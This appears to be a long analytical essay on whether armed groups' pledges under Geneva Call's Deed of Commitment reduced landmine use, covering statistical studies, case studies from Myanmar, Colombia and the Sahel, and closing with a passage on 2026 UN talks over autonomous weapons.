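Most of the evidence on compliance comes from Geneva Call or people who worked for it, including Bongard and Somer, who describe the signatories' record as good. A colleague at Geneva Call wrote their account of the Philippine missions. They also quote the law professor Andrew Clapham, who thought the deed might become better than the treaty at detecting breaches, and disclose that he sat on Geneva Call's board from 2004 to 2010. Geneva Call has an interest in showing that its method works, although this doesn't make the findings wrong, and the organization publishes plenty of unflattering detail.

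Outsiders provide some checks. The Landmine Monitor tracks mine use by armed groups, but the campaign that produces it also gave rise to Geneva Call. The SPLM/A also denied the Monitor information in southern Sudan. UN arms monitors work separately, as the allegation against Puntland shows, but they may not share their sources. Deminers can confirm that a group has destroyed the mines it handed over, but not that it handed over all its mines. Hostile governments have strong reason to report a group's breaches, though they also have some reason to invent them.

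No one could properly check whether the PKK, a signatory, was complying with the deed. Türkiye accused it in 2007 of continuing to use mines, and the group invited an international mission to investigate. Türkiye did not reply to Geneva Call's request to discuss a visit. Local sources suggested that PKK fighters had detonated most of the devices on command, which the deed allows. Victims appeared to have set off a few, but both sides had laid mines in the past and no one could establish when these were laid. Geneva Call recorded no conclusive evidence of a breach, but it was unlikely to find any without access to the sites.

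## Does signing a deed change what an armed group does

Geneva Call can sometimes establish that a signatory broke its pledge, but it cannot observe what the group would have done without one. In *International Conventions and Non-State Actors* (2018), Gleditsch, Hug and colleagues tried to estimate the effect of signing by comparing groups that had signed the Deed of Commitment with groups that had not. They found that signing made a group much less likely to use mines, but the effect appears only after they correct for which groups chose to sign, and that correction rests on assumptions that are hard to check.

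### A game between a government and an armed group

Four political scientists start with a mathematical model of why anyone would sign. In it, a government and an armed group are at war. The government decides first whether to join the Mine Ban Treaty, and the group then decides whether to sign the deed. If the group signs after the government has refused, the government gets a second chance to join. Finally, each side that has signed decides whether to comply, without knowing what the other will do.

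Their choices depend on four quantities:

- wG is the military cost to the government of giving up mines. The group gains the same amount.
- wA is the military cost to the group of giving up mines, which the government gains.
- rG is the government's gain in reputation if it joins first. If it joins second, it gains nothing, and if it still refuses after the group has signed, it loses twice rG.
- c is what either side pays if it signs and then cheats.

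Each side can be "nice" or "mean". For a nice actor, c is twice the military cost of giving up mines, so it complies once it has signed. For a mean actor, c is only half the military cost, so it signs and cheats. (The main text of the author manuscript swaps these two values, but the proofs in the appendix have them right.) Neither side knows the other's type, so each must estimate the chance that the other is nice.

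Suppose that wG is 5, wA is 4 and rG is 3, and that the government has refused to join. If the group now signs, the government loses 6 by refusing again. A nice government loses only 5 by joining and complying, and a mean one loses only 2.5 by joining and cheating, so either type joins the ban.

The group can work out in advance whether signing is worthwhile. If it signs and complies, it loses 4, but it gains 5 if the government is nice and nothing if the government is mean. A nice group therefore signs only if it thinks the chance that the government will comply is above 4/5. For a mean group the threshold is 2/5, because it loses only 2 by signing and cheating.

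The government has to decide whether to wait for the group. If it joins at once, it gains 3 in reputation, but the group then has no reason to sign, because it already benefits from the government's compliance. If the government waits and the group signs, the government gives up the 3 but gains 4 if the group complies. A government that expects the group to sign therefore does better to wait if it thinks the chance that the group is nice is above 3/4.

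Other numbers give quite different results. If the government lost 7 instead of 5 by giving up mines, nobody would sign. A nice government would rather lose 6 in reputation than 7 on the battlefield, and a mean one would only cheat, so the group would gain nothing by signing. If the group lost 12 instead of 4 by giving up mines, it would never sign. Only a mean government would sign, because it would lose 2.5 but gain 3 in reputation, so a government's signature would be a sign that it meant to cheat.

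### How the game compares with the record

Few of the signatures follow the sequence in the worked example. Gleditsch and colleagues list 41 armed groups that had signed the deed. Only three signed before a government that later joined the treaty, one in Sudan and two in Iraq. Five signed after their government had joined, which no group in the model would do. The other 33 signed in countries whose governments had not joined by 2009, when the data end. Somalia, home to 17 of the 41 groups, barely had a government to pressure, but the model fits only three of the 24 groups elsewhere.

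Iraq is also a doubtful example of the mechanism, and Sudan fits better. In the model, a government joins the treaty because a rebel group's signature has embarrassed it, but in Iraq the Kurdish signatories pressed for the treaty from inside the national government.

Governments joined the landmine ban in about 8% of the yearly observations in which the armed group had already signed a deed, and in about 3% of those in which it hadn't. But the higher figure comes from only three cases, and a gap of that size would arise by chance roughly one time in five.

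The model probably fits poorly because it assumes that groups gain no reputation by signing. The authors make this assumption because nobody expects rebels to sign humanitarian conventions. In the model, a group signs only to draw its enemy into the ban, but real groups have also signed to improve their image and to get help clearing mines. The authors themselves suggest that the deed works because it offers groups a rare chance of international recognition. Their statistical estimates do not depend on the model being right, so they should be considered separately.

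### What the authors counted

The data pair governments with armed groups that had fought them, in countries where Geneva Call was active. Each pair has one observation per year, from Geneva Call's arrival in the region (2000 in Africa and Asia) up to 2009. The groups had to be politically active, have an armed wing, and have taken part since 1989 in a conflict with at least 25 battle deaths in one year. There are 666 observations, but in 212 of them it was unclear whether the group was still active and armed. Because of gaps in the data, the main estimates use 310 observations for governments and 266 for groups.

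The researchers used the Armed Conflict Database of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, to record whether either side had used mines in each year. They chose it over the Landmine Monitor, which they considered less systematic. They also accounted for the group's size, its control of territory and whether the conflict was active that year.

A simple comparison of signatories and non-signatories would be subject to the selection effect. The study therefore used a trivariate probit, which estimates three things together: whether the government had joined the treaty, whether the group had signed the deed, and whether the side in question used mines. This method allows for unmeasured traits, such as a leader's temperament, that might affect both signing and mine use.

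| Signature and whose mine use it might affect | Simple estimate | With selection modelled | A 50% chance of use becomes (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deed, on the group | 0.042 | -1.015 | 16% (3% to 46%) |
| Treaty, on the group | 0.507 | 0.804 | 79% (55% to 93%) |
| Treaty, on the government | -0.647 | -0.547 | 29% (8% to 62%) |
| Deed, on the government | 0.283 | -0.185 | 43% (15% to 75%) |

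Before the correction, the deed seemed to make no difference to the groups that signed it. After the correction, the estimate is -1.015, with a standard error of 0.466. The negative sign means that mine use was less likely. A group with a 50% chance of using mines in a given year would have a chance of about 16% after signing. The range around that figure is very wide, from almost no mine use to hardly any change.

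A government's membership of the treaty appears to make the group it is fighting more likely to use mines. If the government joins the treaty and the group signs a deed, the two effects nearly cancel out, and a 50% chance that the group uses mines falls only to about 42%. This is weak evidence that the treaty provokes rebels into laying mines, because the estimate may partly reflect which wars the member governments were fighting. Those governments include Colombia, the Philippines and Türkiye, whose opponents relied heavily on home-made bombs.

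### The correction behind the result

Correcting for selection usually makes a pledge look less effective, but here it made the deed look more effective. The estimated correlation between the unmeasured causes of signing and those of mine use was about 0.77, which suggests that signatories were, for unmeasured reasons, more inclined to use mines than other groups. If the deed cut signatories' chance of using mines in a given year from 80% to 43%, and non-signatories also had a 43% chance, a simple comparison of the two groups would miss the reduction.

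There is good reason to think that signatories started out with worse records on mine use than non-signatories. Pascal Bongard of Geneva Call said that it mostly approached groups with a history of using mines. But he also said that Sudan's SPLM/A had stopped using mines before it signed, so at least one prominent signatory fits the usual selection effect, in which groups that already comply are more likely to sign.

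The data do not settle which kind of signatory was more common. The 95% range for the hidden correlation runs from slightly below zero to almost 1. If the true correlation were zero, the correction would make no difference, and the best estimate of the deed's effect would again be roughly zero. The evidence that the deed works is therefore only as strong as the evidence that its signatories were the worse offenders to begin with. A table of each signatory's mine use in the years before and after it signed would help check this.

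The correction works best when the model includes a variable that makes a group more likely to sign but is otherwise unrelated to its mine use. One candidate in the model is whether the group had already signed by the previous year. This predicts very well whether it is a signatory now, since no group had ever left the deed, but a leader who disliked mines last year probably still dislikes them. Another candidate is the government's own past use of mines. In the model, this affects whether the group signs but not whether it lays mines, which is hard to believe because rebels may well lay mines in response to the government's.

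An earlier version of the research shows how much such choices matter. In a 2011 working paper with the same title, Gleditsch and colleagues did include the government's past mine use among the possible causes of the group's mine use. Signatories used mines less even in the simple comparison, and the effect only just reached statistical significance after correcting for selection. The later version found no effect in the simple comparison and a clear one after the correction. It is somewhat reassuring that both versions found that the deed reduced mine use with selection taken into account.

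### About a dozen signatories

The 266 observations of groups contain less information than 266 separate groups would, because the same groups appear year after year. The authors' tally of signing decisions includes only 13 signatures by armed groups, 11 before the government had joined the treaty and two after. Most of the 41 signatories are missing, largely because many were small organisations or splinter groups that the conflict data do not cover.

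Somali factions are less of a problem than the full list suggests. The 11 groups that signed before their governments did came from eight countries, so at most four were Somali. The paper also repeats the analysis without Somalia, and again with only the groups that Geneva Call had engaged, and it recalculates the uncertainty to allow for repeated observations of the same group. It reports that these checks "overwhelmingly confirm" the main findings, with occasional deviations in the smallest samples. One unusual country is therefore unlikely to have produced the result, but the sample still has only a dozen or so signatories.

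Some well-behaved groups may also be among the non-signatories. *Can International Humanitarian Law Restrain Armed Groups?* (Konaev and Fazal, 2018) reports that the Free Aceh Movement in Indonesia declined to sign because the government would not allow verification missions, and the group feared it could not disprove false accusations without them. If other careful groups reasoned the same way, comparing signatories with non-signatories would make the deed look less effective than it was.

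### Counting bombs that the deed allows

The most serious problem with the data is that the database counts anti-personnel mines together with all other mines and improvised explosive devices, including the remote-controlled bombs that the deed permits. According to the ICRC, Geneva Call concluded in its 2009 investigation of the MILF that some of the devices used against the army were remote-controlled. A group that replaced all its tripwires with remote controls would be keeping its pledge, but the database would still count it as a user.

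Finding an effect despite errors of this kind, which would normally hide one, doesn't necessarily strengthen the evidence for the deed. The result would mean that signatories were less likely to use explosive devices of any kind, including many they had never promised to give up. The deed could have had this effect if commanders found it easier to ban every device than to explain the difference to their fighters. A simpler explanation is that some signatories were fighting less. The analysis accounts for whether a conflict passed 25 battle deaths in a given year, but fighting can decline considerably before deaths fall below that number.

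The other estimates also suggest that the database mostly recorded roadside bombs. The paper assumes that mines are most useful to groups defending territory and that large groups depend on them less. Yet groups with territory were less likely to use the weapons in the database, and larger groups were more likely to. The paper presents this as support for its theory, although its assumptions imply the opposite pattern. Roadside bombs would explain the results better, because a large guerrilla force without a fixed front has plenty of use for them.

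The measure also records only whether a group used mines in a given year. A group that laid 2,000 mines in the year before it signed and five in the year after would count as a user in both years. This would hide a drop that matters greatly to villagers and make the deed look less effective than it was.

### What the study found about governments

Gleditsch and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion than the numbers support when they say that the Mine Ban Treaty's effect on governments disappears after accounting for the decision to join. The Peace Science Digest's *Influencing Armed Nonstate Actors to Comply with Humanitarian Norms* repeats this as a suggestion that joining has no independent effect on state behaviour.

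The estimate barely changed, from -0.647 to -0.547, and still implies that joining cut a 50% chance of mine use to about 29%. But the standard error nearly doubled, from 0.230 to 0.440, and the corrected range includes a very large reduction in mine use, no effect and a modest increase. The estimate is therefore imprecise, and it doesn't show that the treaty had no effect.

The correction also found almost no hidden connection between a government's decision to join and its mine use, with a correlation of about -0.01. Governments that had used mines before were less likely to join, as sceptics of the treaty argue, but the simple comparison already accounted for past use. That left little to correct, and the result was less certain because a more complicated model was applied to the same few governments.

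The 2011 version had instead concluded that joining made governments more likely to use mines. Because the estimated effect changed from harmful to mildly helpful between two versions of the same research, it is weak evidence either way. These figures also concern governments that joined, so they have no direct bearing on whether the norm restrained states that stayed outside.

### Which groups make promises

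Konaev and Fazal found that strong secessionist groups were almost 60% more likely than weak ones to sign the mine deed in the first place. Secessionists want other countries to recognise a new state, so they have reason to look law-abiding, and a strong group can afford better weapons than mines. Fazal argues in *Rebellion, War Aims & the Laws of War* (2017) that secessionists are also especially likely to comply with the laws of war in general.

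If she is right, the same ambition makes a group more likely both to sign and to comply, which is a selection effect. Konaev and Fazal add that signatories of the mine deed show "very high levels of compliance", for example in reporting and destroying their stocks. This is encouraging, but it does not show that the deed caused the compliance.

Hyeran Jo, a political scientist at Texas A&M University, makes a broader version of the argument in *Compliant Rebels* (2015), which covers groups active between 1989 and 2009. She argues that rebels who seek legitimacy are more likely to obey international law. She identifies them by their political programmes, their ties to the population and foreign sponsors who care about human rights. Groups that put military gains first, or whose sponsors are indifferent to abuses, show little respect for the rules.

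Her opening example is the Farabundo Martí National Liberation Front (FMLN) in El Salvador. It kidnapped people and killed government sympathisers, but it committed far fewer abuses than the army and maintained good relations with civilians. In 1988 it presented its methods as consistent with humanitarian norms, and in July 1990, after roughly nine years of war, it signed a human rights agreement with the government. Its restraint came well before the agreement, so the agreement can't have caused it. But a researcher who looked only at 1991 would see a group largely keeping its promise.

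Jo's evidence concerns kinds of restraint other than giving up mines. She reports that 30% of rebel groups let the ICRC visit their detainees at some point, but her count, 47 of 251 groups, is 19%. By either figure, most groups never did. The comparison with mines is imperfect because a group can allow prison visits without giving up any weapons.

Public promises are about as uncommon. *Signaling restraint* (Jo, Alley and colleagues, 2021) reports that about 20% of contemporary rebel groups have expressed commitment to international law. These groups tend to be clearly organised and to have non-military support from abroad, and they are especially likely to make such commitments near peace negotiations. That timing makes it hard to separate the effect of a pledge from that of a peace process. The FARC in Colombia, for instance, had never signed the deed when it began removing mines in 2015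 as part of its peace process.

Jo found a similar pattern in the UN's action plans on child soldiers, which some rebel groups signed between 2000 and 2015. The groups most likely to sign had moderated their aims after holding territory or after peace talks, and faced a government that felt insecure. But Gleditsch and colleagues found that groups that held territory were less likely to sign the mine deed. Both findings could be right, because governing a population may make a group care more about its reputation, but mines help it hold territory and are harder to replace than child soldiers, whose roles adults can fill.

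Jo, Yi and Barrett's study of three Philippine groups, *Humanitarian rebels?*, also reports that groups seeking legitimacy at home were more likely to accept humanitarian engagement. None of these studies of signing shows whether a pledge later changes conduct, but they help researchers identify comparable groups, such as two secessionist movements of similar strength, only one of which has signed.

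### Restraint without a pledge

Some groups limit their use of mines for reasons unrelated to norms. According to the Swedish Defence University's *Unearthing restraint*, Henrique Garbino's doctoral thesis starts from an estimate that about three in four armed groups active in 2005 used mines. One of its four studies, whose title includes the phrase "It wasn't because of human rights", draws on interviews with former members of Colombia's right-wing paramilitaries. They made only limited use of mines, for reasons that included their cost and lack of tactical value. Comparing such a group with a signatory that also limited its use would make the deed look useless, even if the deed was the signatory's reason for doing so.

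Garbino's work on Colombian guerrillas also complicates Jo's argument. The guerrillas laid more mines in areas where their supporters lived, although a group that depends on civilians might be expected to avoid mines there. They usually placed these mines further from settlements, roads and clinics, but not from schools, which the fighting forces often occupied. Strong community organisations also led groups to lay mines further from civilians. An annual record of whether a group used mines would not show this restraint.

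Restraint can also take years to develop. According to the Swedish Defence University's *Doctoral thesis sheds new light on restraint in war* (2026), Garbino found that restraint can begin as a legal commitment or a tactical choice and become part of a group's doctrine and training, until its fighters no longer experience it as a choice. Gleditsch and colleagues assume in their estimates that a deed has the same effect in its first year as in its ninth. The MILF was slow to teach its fighters the ban, so most of any benefit would have come after the data end.

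## Armed groups that the mine ban has not restrained

The groups most often blamed for laying mines today have not signed the Deed of Commitment. Armed groups used anti-personnel mines in at least 13 countries in 2024 and 2025, ten of them members of the Mine Ban Treaty. The 2026 *Landmine Monitor* shows no improvement. The Associated Press lists 12 countries where the *Monitor* found new use by armed groups and separately describes widespread use by militias in Myanmar, bringing the total to 13 again.

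Improvised mines killed or injured 2,077 people in 2024, a third of all recorded casualties, while factory-made anti-personnel mines accounted for 1,540. MAG reports that the use of improvised mines is still increasing, but does not say how many people they killed or injured in 2025.

Armed groups seem about as likely to lay mines in countries that have joined the ban as in those that have not. Countries in the ban made up 77% of those where armed groups used mines, and 84% of all states at the time. Comparing only countries at war would be fairer, but there is no sign in these figures that armed groups follow their government's example.

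The evidence is also much better for some of the 13 than for others. Nine of the ten members are in or near the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines treats those nine as a group because reports are scarce, incidents seem sporadic and independent researchers can rarely get in. The campaign often can't confirm that a victim set off the device. The tenth member, Colombia, has a detailed government database.

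In Pakistan, which has not joined the ban, the main uncertainty is who laid the mines. The campaign's local partner counted 5 incidents involving anti-personnel mines in 2022, 22 in 2023 and 43 in 2024, but the press seldom identifies the group responsible.

### Mines that nobody has to buy

An armed group can make mines in a workshop, so the end of the mine trade hinders it less than a government that would need a factory to replace its suppliers. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines reports that armed groups have made their own victim-activated mines in recent years in Colombia, Egypt, Gaza, India, Myanmar and Yemen.

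A simple mine can be very cheap. In March 2024 a seller in Ukraine advertised metal-cased mines, designed to hold a block of TNT, for about $2.50 each in orders of a thousand, though the price may not have included the explosive. Ukrainian volunteers have also made mine casings on 3D printers. A workshop has almost no fixed costs, unlike a new production line, so each home-made mine may cost little more in a batch of fifty than in a batch of fifty thousand.

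Armed groups can also get mines without buying them, by capturing them. Photographs reviewed by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines indicate that armed groups in Myanmar captured army-made anti-personnel mines every month from January 2022 to August 2025, in almost every part of the country.

### Why a small force wants them

In 2019, an official at Myanmar's defence ministry told the campaign's researchers that soldiers in border areas lay mines around their positions "but only if their numbers are small". Mines reduce the number of soldiers needed to stand guard. This reasoning should apply to guerrilla forces even more often than to armies, because most guerrilla forces are outnumbered nearly everywhere they operate.

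Some groups that lay mines try to limit the harm. The Karen National Liberation Army (KNLA), which has fought Myanmar's government for decades, mined a road in Hpapun township in January 2025 after warning villagers. The mines still killed one Buddhist monk and injured another. India's Maoist rebels have also warned about mined areas, and in 2024 they admitted responsibility and expressed regret for a mine that killed a villager. Yet the campaign has attributed civilian casualties to their improvised mines every year since 2009.

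This conduct is closer to the older law, which requires fighters to reduce the danger to civilians, than to the ban. Both groups operate among villagers and have reason to care about their opinion. Hyeran Jo argues that rebels who seek legitimacy respect humanitarian rules. She may therefore be right about these groups even if they keep using mines. A commander loses little by giving a warning, but he may lose a position he can't otherwise hold if he renounces mines.

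### The obstacles to contact

Governments can prevent talks by refusing visas or access, as India and Türkiye have done. Counter-terrorism law can also make talks risky. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the US Supreme Court upheld a ban on "material support" for designated terrorist organisations, even when the support is training in how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. One of the groups in that case was the PKK, which had signed the mine deed four years earlier.

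An American who taught fighters which devices the deed prohibits might break the law if their group was on the US list of terrorist organisations. That list includes Colombia's ELN, the Pakistani Taliban and the main jihadist coalition in the Sahel. The law does not forbid merely meeting these groups. A Swiss organisation such as Geneva Call faces less legal risk than an American one, though it may still have to reassure American donors. Nobody can count the pledges that such laws have prevented, because there is no record of talks that never started.

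Outsiders may also have little to offer armed groups. Help with clearing mines was the most practical reason to sign the deed, but Myanmar bars international organisations from clearance operations, according to Mizzima's *Myanmar records world's highest landmine casualties as conflict intensifies, says Landmine Monitor*. Niger received minimal or no foreign money for mine action in 2024, so a group there could not expect a pledge to bring a clearance team.

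New pledges have become rare. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines counts at least 70 armed groups that have renounced anti-personnel mines since 1997. Of these, 48 signed Geneva Call's deed, and most of the others made their own declarations. The deed had 41 signatories in February 2012, so it has gained only seven in more than 13 years. No group made a new pledge between January 2024 and October 2025. Legal barriers may be part of the reason, and most of the groups willing to sign may also have done so already.

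### Myanmar since the coup

The army seized power in Myanmar in February 2021, and ethnic armed groups, some decades old, and hundreds of new resistance units have fought in the war that followed. Recorded casualties of mines and other explosive remnants rose from 545 in 2022 to 1,003 in 2023 and 2,029 in 2024, then fell slightly to 1,891 in 2025. Anti-personnel mines caused two-thirds of the casualties in 2024, and Mizzima reports suspected contamination in 211 of the country's 330 townships.

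The army lays mines around bases, phone towers and pipelines. Its opponents mine roads, paths and the approaches to their own positions. It is hard to tell who laid a particular mine because media close to the army report incidents they blame on its opponents, media close to the resistance report incidents they blame on the army, and very few incidents appear in both. Local reporters also call command-detonated roadside bombs "landmines", though the deed allows these bombs.

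The International Campaign to Ban Landmines attributes an increasing number of explosions on road verges, 91 in all, to resistance groups. Motor scooters triggered the explosions, and the riders nearly always survived with injuries, so the campaign infers that the devices were probably anti-personnel mines. The inference is reasonable, since a charge meant for an army truck would usually kill someone on a scooter, but it relies on the injuries rather than evidence from the devices.

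Several groups from Myanmar, most of them small, signed the deed between 2003 and 2007. The two that matter in the present war are the Chin National Front, which signed in 2006, and the Palaung State Liberation Front, which signed in 2007 and two years later formed the Ta'ang National Liberation Army, now a major force in northern Shan State. The campaign's 2025 report does not link either group by name to a particular mine incident. This is weak evidence that they complied, because the report attributes 91 explosions to unnamed resistance groups, and some of those explosions were in Chin and Shan states, where the two signatories operate.

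A broader promise has failed. In October 2015 eight ethnic armed groups signed a nationwide ceasefire with the government, promising to "end planting of mines" and to cooperate in clearing them. The campaign considers that commitment defunct since the coup. The signatories included the Karen National Union, the political body to which the KNLA belongs, and the Democratic Karen Buddhist Army, whose mines injured or killed a civilian in June 2025. The government's army kept using mines in every year of the ceasefire, so the groups had little reason to feel bound by their promise once the ceasefire collapsed.

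The opposition has promised even less. The National Unity Government, which politicians ousted in the coup set up as a rival to the junta, has taken no step towards joining the treaty, although Myanmar's anti-junta envoy votes in support of the treaty at the UN. It is also unclear how many fighters would follow a pledge by the rival government. It claimed more than 300 People's Defence Force units in May 2023, and many units declare allegiance to it, but they would not necessarily hand over their mines.

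The Arakan Army, which controls much of Rakhine State in the west, also uses minefields to control who crosses the border with Bangladesh and to raise some money. It captured the border in May 2024, opened paths through the minefields and charged travellers for a guide. A Rohingya woman said she and her brother each paid 10,000 kyats, a little under $5, for a one-month pass. Local groups accuse the Arakan Army of laying new mines on border paths that November. The control and income that minefields provide may give the group a reason to keep them in territory it governs.

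Mines that resistance fighters lay against soldiers also kill villagers whom the army sends ahead of its troops. In June 2024 soldiers seized people from a village in Sagaing region and made them clear mines that a local People's Defence Force unit had planted near a monastery. One villager died and two were severely injured. The army is responsible for this crime, but a resistance commander who mines a route the army uses can no longer assume that the victims will be soldiers.

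### Colombia before and after the FARC

The FARC, for decades Colombia's largest guerrilla movement, never signed the deed. In March 2015, during peace talks in Havana, it agreed with the government to clear some of its mines. The charity Norwegian People's Aid led the project, army engineers removed the mines, and FARC members helped find them. Work began at El Orejón, a village in the north-west, more than a year before the two sides reached their peace accord in 2016.

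By then the FARC expected to disarm, so it was giving up a weapon it would soon have no use for. The norm may still have influenced the negotiators' choice to begin with mines, which they presumably picked because Colombians and foreign governments would value their removal. The clearance also took place before the war had formally ended, when FARC commanders could not be certain that they would never need a minefield again. However, the early work covered only a few sites and is not evidence that the whole movement had stopped using mines.

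The accord bound an organisation that soon disarmed. Fighters who rejected the accord or later took up arms again had made no commitments, and they now lay most of Colombia's mines.

| Blamed for mine incidents in Colombia | 2024 | January to July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| FARC dissidents | 708 | 529 |
| ELN | 164 | 157 |
| Other or unidentified groups | 58 | 68 |
| Not enough evidence | 77 | 34 |
| Total | 1,007 | 788 |

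The International Campaign to Ban Landmines reports these figures from the official database. The total for 2024 was 13% higher than for 2023, and the monthly rate rose by about another third in early 2025. Colombia's government is fighting the groups it blames, so the shares should be treated with some caution. The army went further in August 2024, attributing 91% of the mines it had destroyed that year to FARC dissidents.

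When a group splits, the fighters most committed to the war are the most likely to leave, and they may also be the ones who most want mines. The split therefore leaves many of the people it was most important to restrain outside the pledge. A deed has the same problem as a peace accord, because a breakaway faction can always say that its former leaders signed only for themselves.

Colombia also allows a rare comparison between humanitarian contact and a political settlement. The government let Geneva Call approach the ELN more freely than the FARC. Yet the FARC cleared mines, through its talks with the government, while the ELN, which has reached no lasting settlement, is still laying them. Two groups are too few to establish a general rule, but the comparison suggests that an end to the fighting mattered more than access to the people promoting the deed.

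### Armed groups in and around the Sahel

Jama'at Nusrat al-Islam wal-Muslimin (JNIM), a coalition linked to al-Qaeda, reportedly used improvised mines in Benin, Burkina Faso, Mali and Togo in 2024 and 2025. Islamic State West Africa Province and Boko Haram used them in Niger and Nigeria. Many of the recorded victims were doing ordinary work. Three farmers died near Monguno in Nigeria in August 2024 when one of them stepped on a device. In September 2025, an explosion in northern Togo killed a refugee family of five travelling by donkey cart.

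The Togo case shows why researchers are unsure about these countries. A device under a cart track may explode only under the weight of a vehicle, in which case the ban probably doesn't cover it. Deminers can sometimes examine similar devices in Colombia or Myanmar, but nobody can safely do so in much of the Sahel.

Groups like JNIM reject the governments whose approval other rebels seek, so they have little to gain from a ceremony in Geneva. Their religion isn't in itself the obstacle, since the MILF, also an Islamist movement, rejected mines partly on religious grounds. But the MILF was negotiating for self-rule within a recognised state and cared about its reputation. This explanation for the Sahel is based on the groups' stated aims, not on any record of an offer they turned down. Some local commanders might still limit their use of mines if the villagers they tax and recruit from demanded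 it.

A wish for recognition hasn't kept other groups in the region from using mines either. In November 2024 a woman in south-west Cameroon died from a device that the International Campaign to Ban Landmines attributes to fighters seeking an independent state called Ambazonia. More confirmed cases like this would count against Tanisha Fazal's argument about law-abiding secessionists, but one alleged incident does not refute it.

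The campaign also attributes victim-activated devices in Mali and the Central African Republic to the Wagner Group, the Russian mercenary force that both governments brought in to fight rebels. Both countries belong to the ban, so if the reports are right, the treaty did not restrain even fighters on the governments' own side.

### What the restrained groups had in common

The best-supported condition for restraint is an end to the fighting, or a real prospect of one. The FARC began clearing mines during peace talks, and the Polisario Front destroyed most of its stock during a ceasefire that dated from 1991. In Myanmar, groups that had promised to stop laying mines were laying them after their ceasefire collapsed. The MILF is a partial exception because it signed as its war intensified, but its fighters kept planting banned devices. This condition also leaves the least room for the norm to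 explain restraint, since groups that expect peace need mines less anyway.

There is also good evidence that a group needs a command that can enforce its promises. In Colombia, the ban has not restrained the dissidents who split from FARC, and even the fairly cohesive MILF took about a decade to teach its fighters the ban. Myanmar's resistance, with hundreds of local units, would probably find this harder. But a strong command does not guarantee restraint, as the Arakan Army appears to have one and uses it to run a minefield.

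The evidence is more mixed for a third condition, that the group wants something outsiders can give. It fits the SPLM/A, which obtained money for demining, and the MILF, which wanted respectability. It also fits the absence of pledges from JNIM. The Karen and Arakan movements fit it poorly, because they want political recognition but still lay mines. Wanting outside approval probably helps when a group can easily do without mines, and much less when it depends on them to hold ground.

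There is only weak evidence that one side in a conflict is more likely to give up mines if its enemy does. Sudan's government found it easier to join the ban after the SPLM/A had renounced mines, and the Myanmar army's constant use of mines gives its opponents an obvious excuse to use them too. But of the 13 states where armed groups have laid mines, ten belong to the ban. Colombia has belonged for more than two decades, and the ELN has not stopped using mines there.

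The cases provide the least evidence about the effect of contact with outsiders. Signing a deed requires contact with Geneva Call, so the signatories' conduct can't be used to tell what would have happened without it. The ELN had contact and kept its mines. In the Sahel, the groups that may be unwilling to give up mines are also the hardest to reach, and no one can tell from their conduct whether unwillingness or limited contact explains it.

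## Could a treaty on autonomous weapons influence the states that refuse it

On 21 November 2026, the members of the CCW agreed in Geneva to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on autonomous weapons by 2028. They left open whether it would be legally binding. Most had wanted a treaty, but Russia would not agree to negotiate one and the United States preferred voluntary rules. Both would probably stay outside a treaty that other states negotiated without them, as they have with the landmine ban. Such a treaty could still put some pressure on them, but most of the conditions that helped the landmine ban influence states outside it are weaker for autonomous weapons.

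### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed in the last days of the conference. He writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants binding rules. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, every operative part was in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday, supporters conceded that the instrument might combine binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and both had been removed by half past three.

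The CCW's expert group has 2027 and 2028 to draft a text. It will then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to the legal news site Jurist, and any member can block either. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". In NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), negotiators defend it as better than nothing. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

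The loss of the words "prohibitions and restrictions" may matter more than the loss of "negotiate". A norm can embarrass a state outside the treaty only if that state's conduct falls short of it. If the 2028 text merely repeats that existing law applies to autonomous weapons, Russia could accept it without changing anything.

### Where the main military powers stand

Løvold blames both Russia and the United States for weakening the text. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting, diplomats accused Russia of filibustering but said the American delegates had looked for wording everyone could accept. The Americans still opposed a binding treaty, though, and had proposed taking five years to sort out a mandate.

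The positions below come mainly from Jurist and the Guardian. Those of India and Israel are older and come from Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022).

| State or group | Reported position |
|---|---|
| Russia | Existing humanitarian law is enough; no negotiations |
| United States | Voluntary norms instead of a binding treaty |
| China, Iran | Open to a new protocol |
| Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Türkiye | A non-binding agreement |
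| Israel | Opposed a binding protocol in 2021 |
| India | Argued in 2022 that autonomous weapons can reduce civilian casualties |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama | A binding treaty, negotiated within a year |

China's openness to a protocol is hard to interpret. China can support one without ever being bound by it in a forum where Russia is certain to block it. A better test would be whether China still supported a treaty in a forum that decided by majority vote.

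The European positions are unclear too. The Guardian describes European and NATO states as willing to accept a new protocol, but it also lists Britain, France and Germany among those that preferred a non-binding agreement. Perhaps these three differed from their neighbours or would have accepted a protocol with little in it.

The size of the majority also depends on what counts as support. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's own tally halfway through the conference. Jurist describes the same 98 states as "supporting or open to negotiating" such an instrument, which is a weaker commitment, so some of them might not join a strict treaty.

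### Voluntary commitments

In 2023 the United States launched a legally non-binding alternative to a treaty, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Only governments that endorse the declaration can attend its follow-up meetings, and Blanchard and Goussac describe the associated work as helping like-minded states build their capacity.

The Netherlands and South Korea began a separate series of summits on military AI, which produced a Blueprint for Action in 2024. The Blueprint affirms that military AI must comply with international law, but it commits participants only to further discussion of how to ensure this. Russia was not invited to the 2023 and 2024 summits. In February 2025, France hosted the launch of another declaration, on keeping human control over weapons that use AI.

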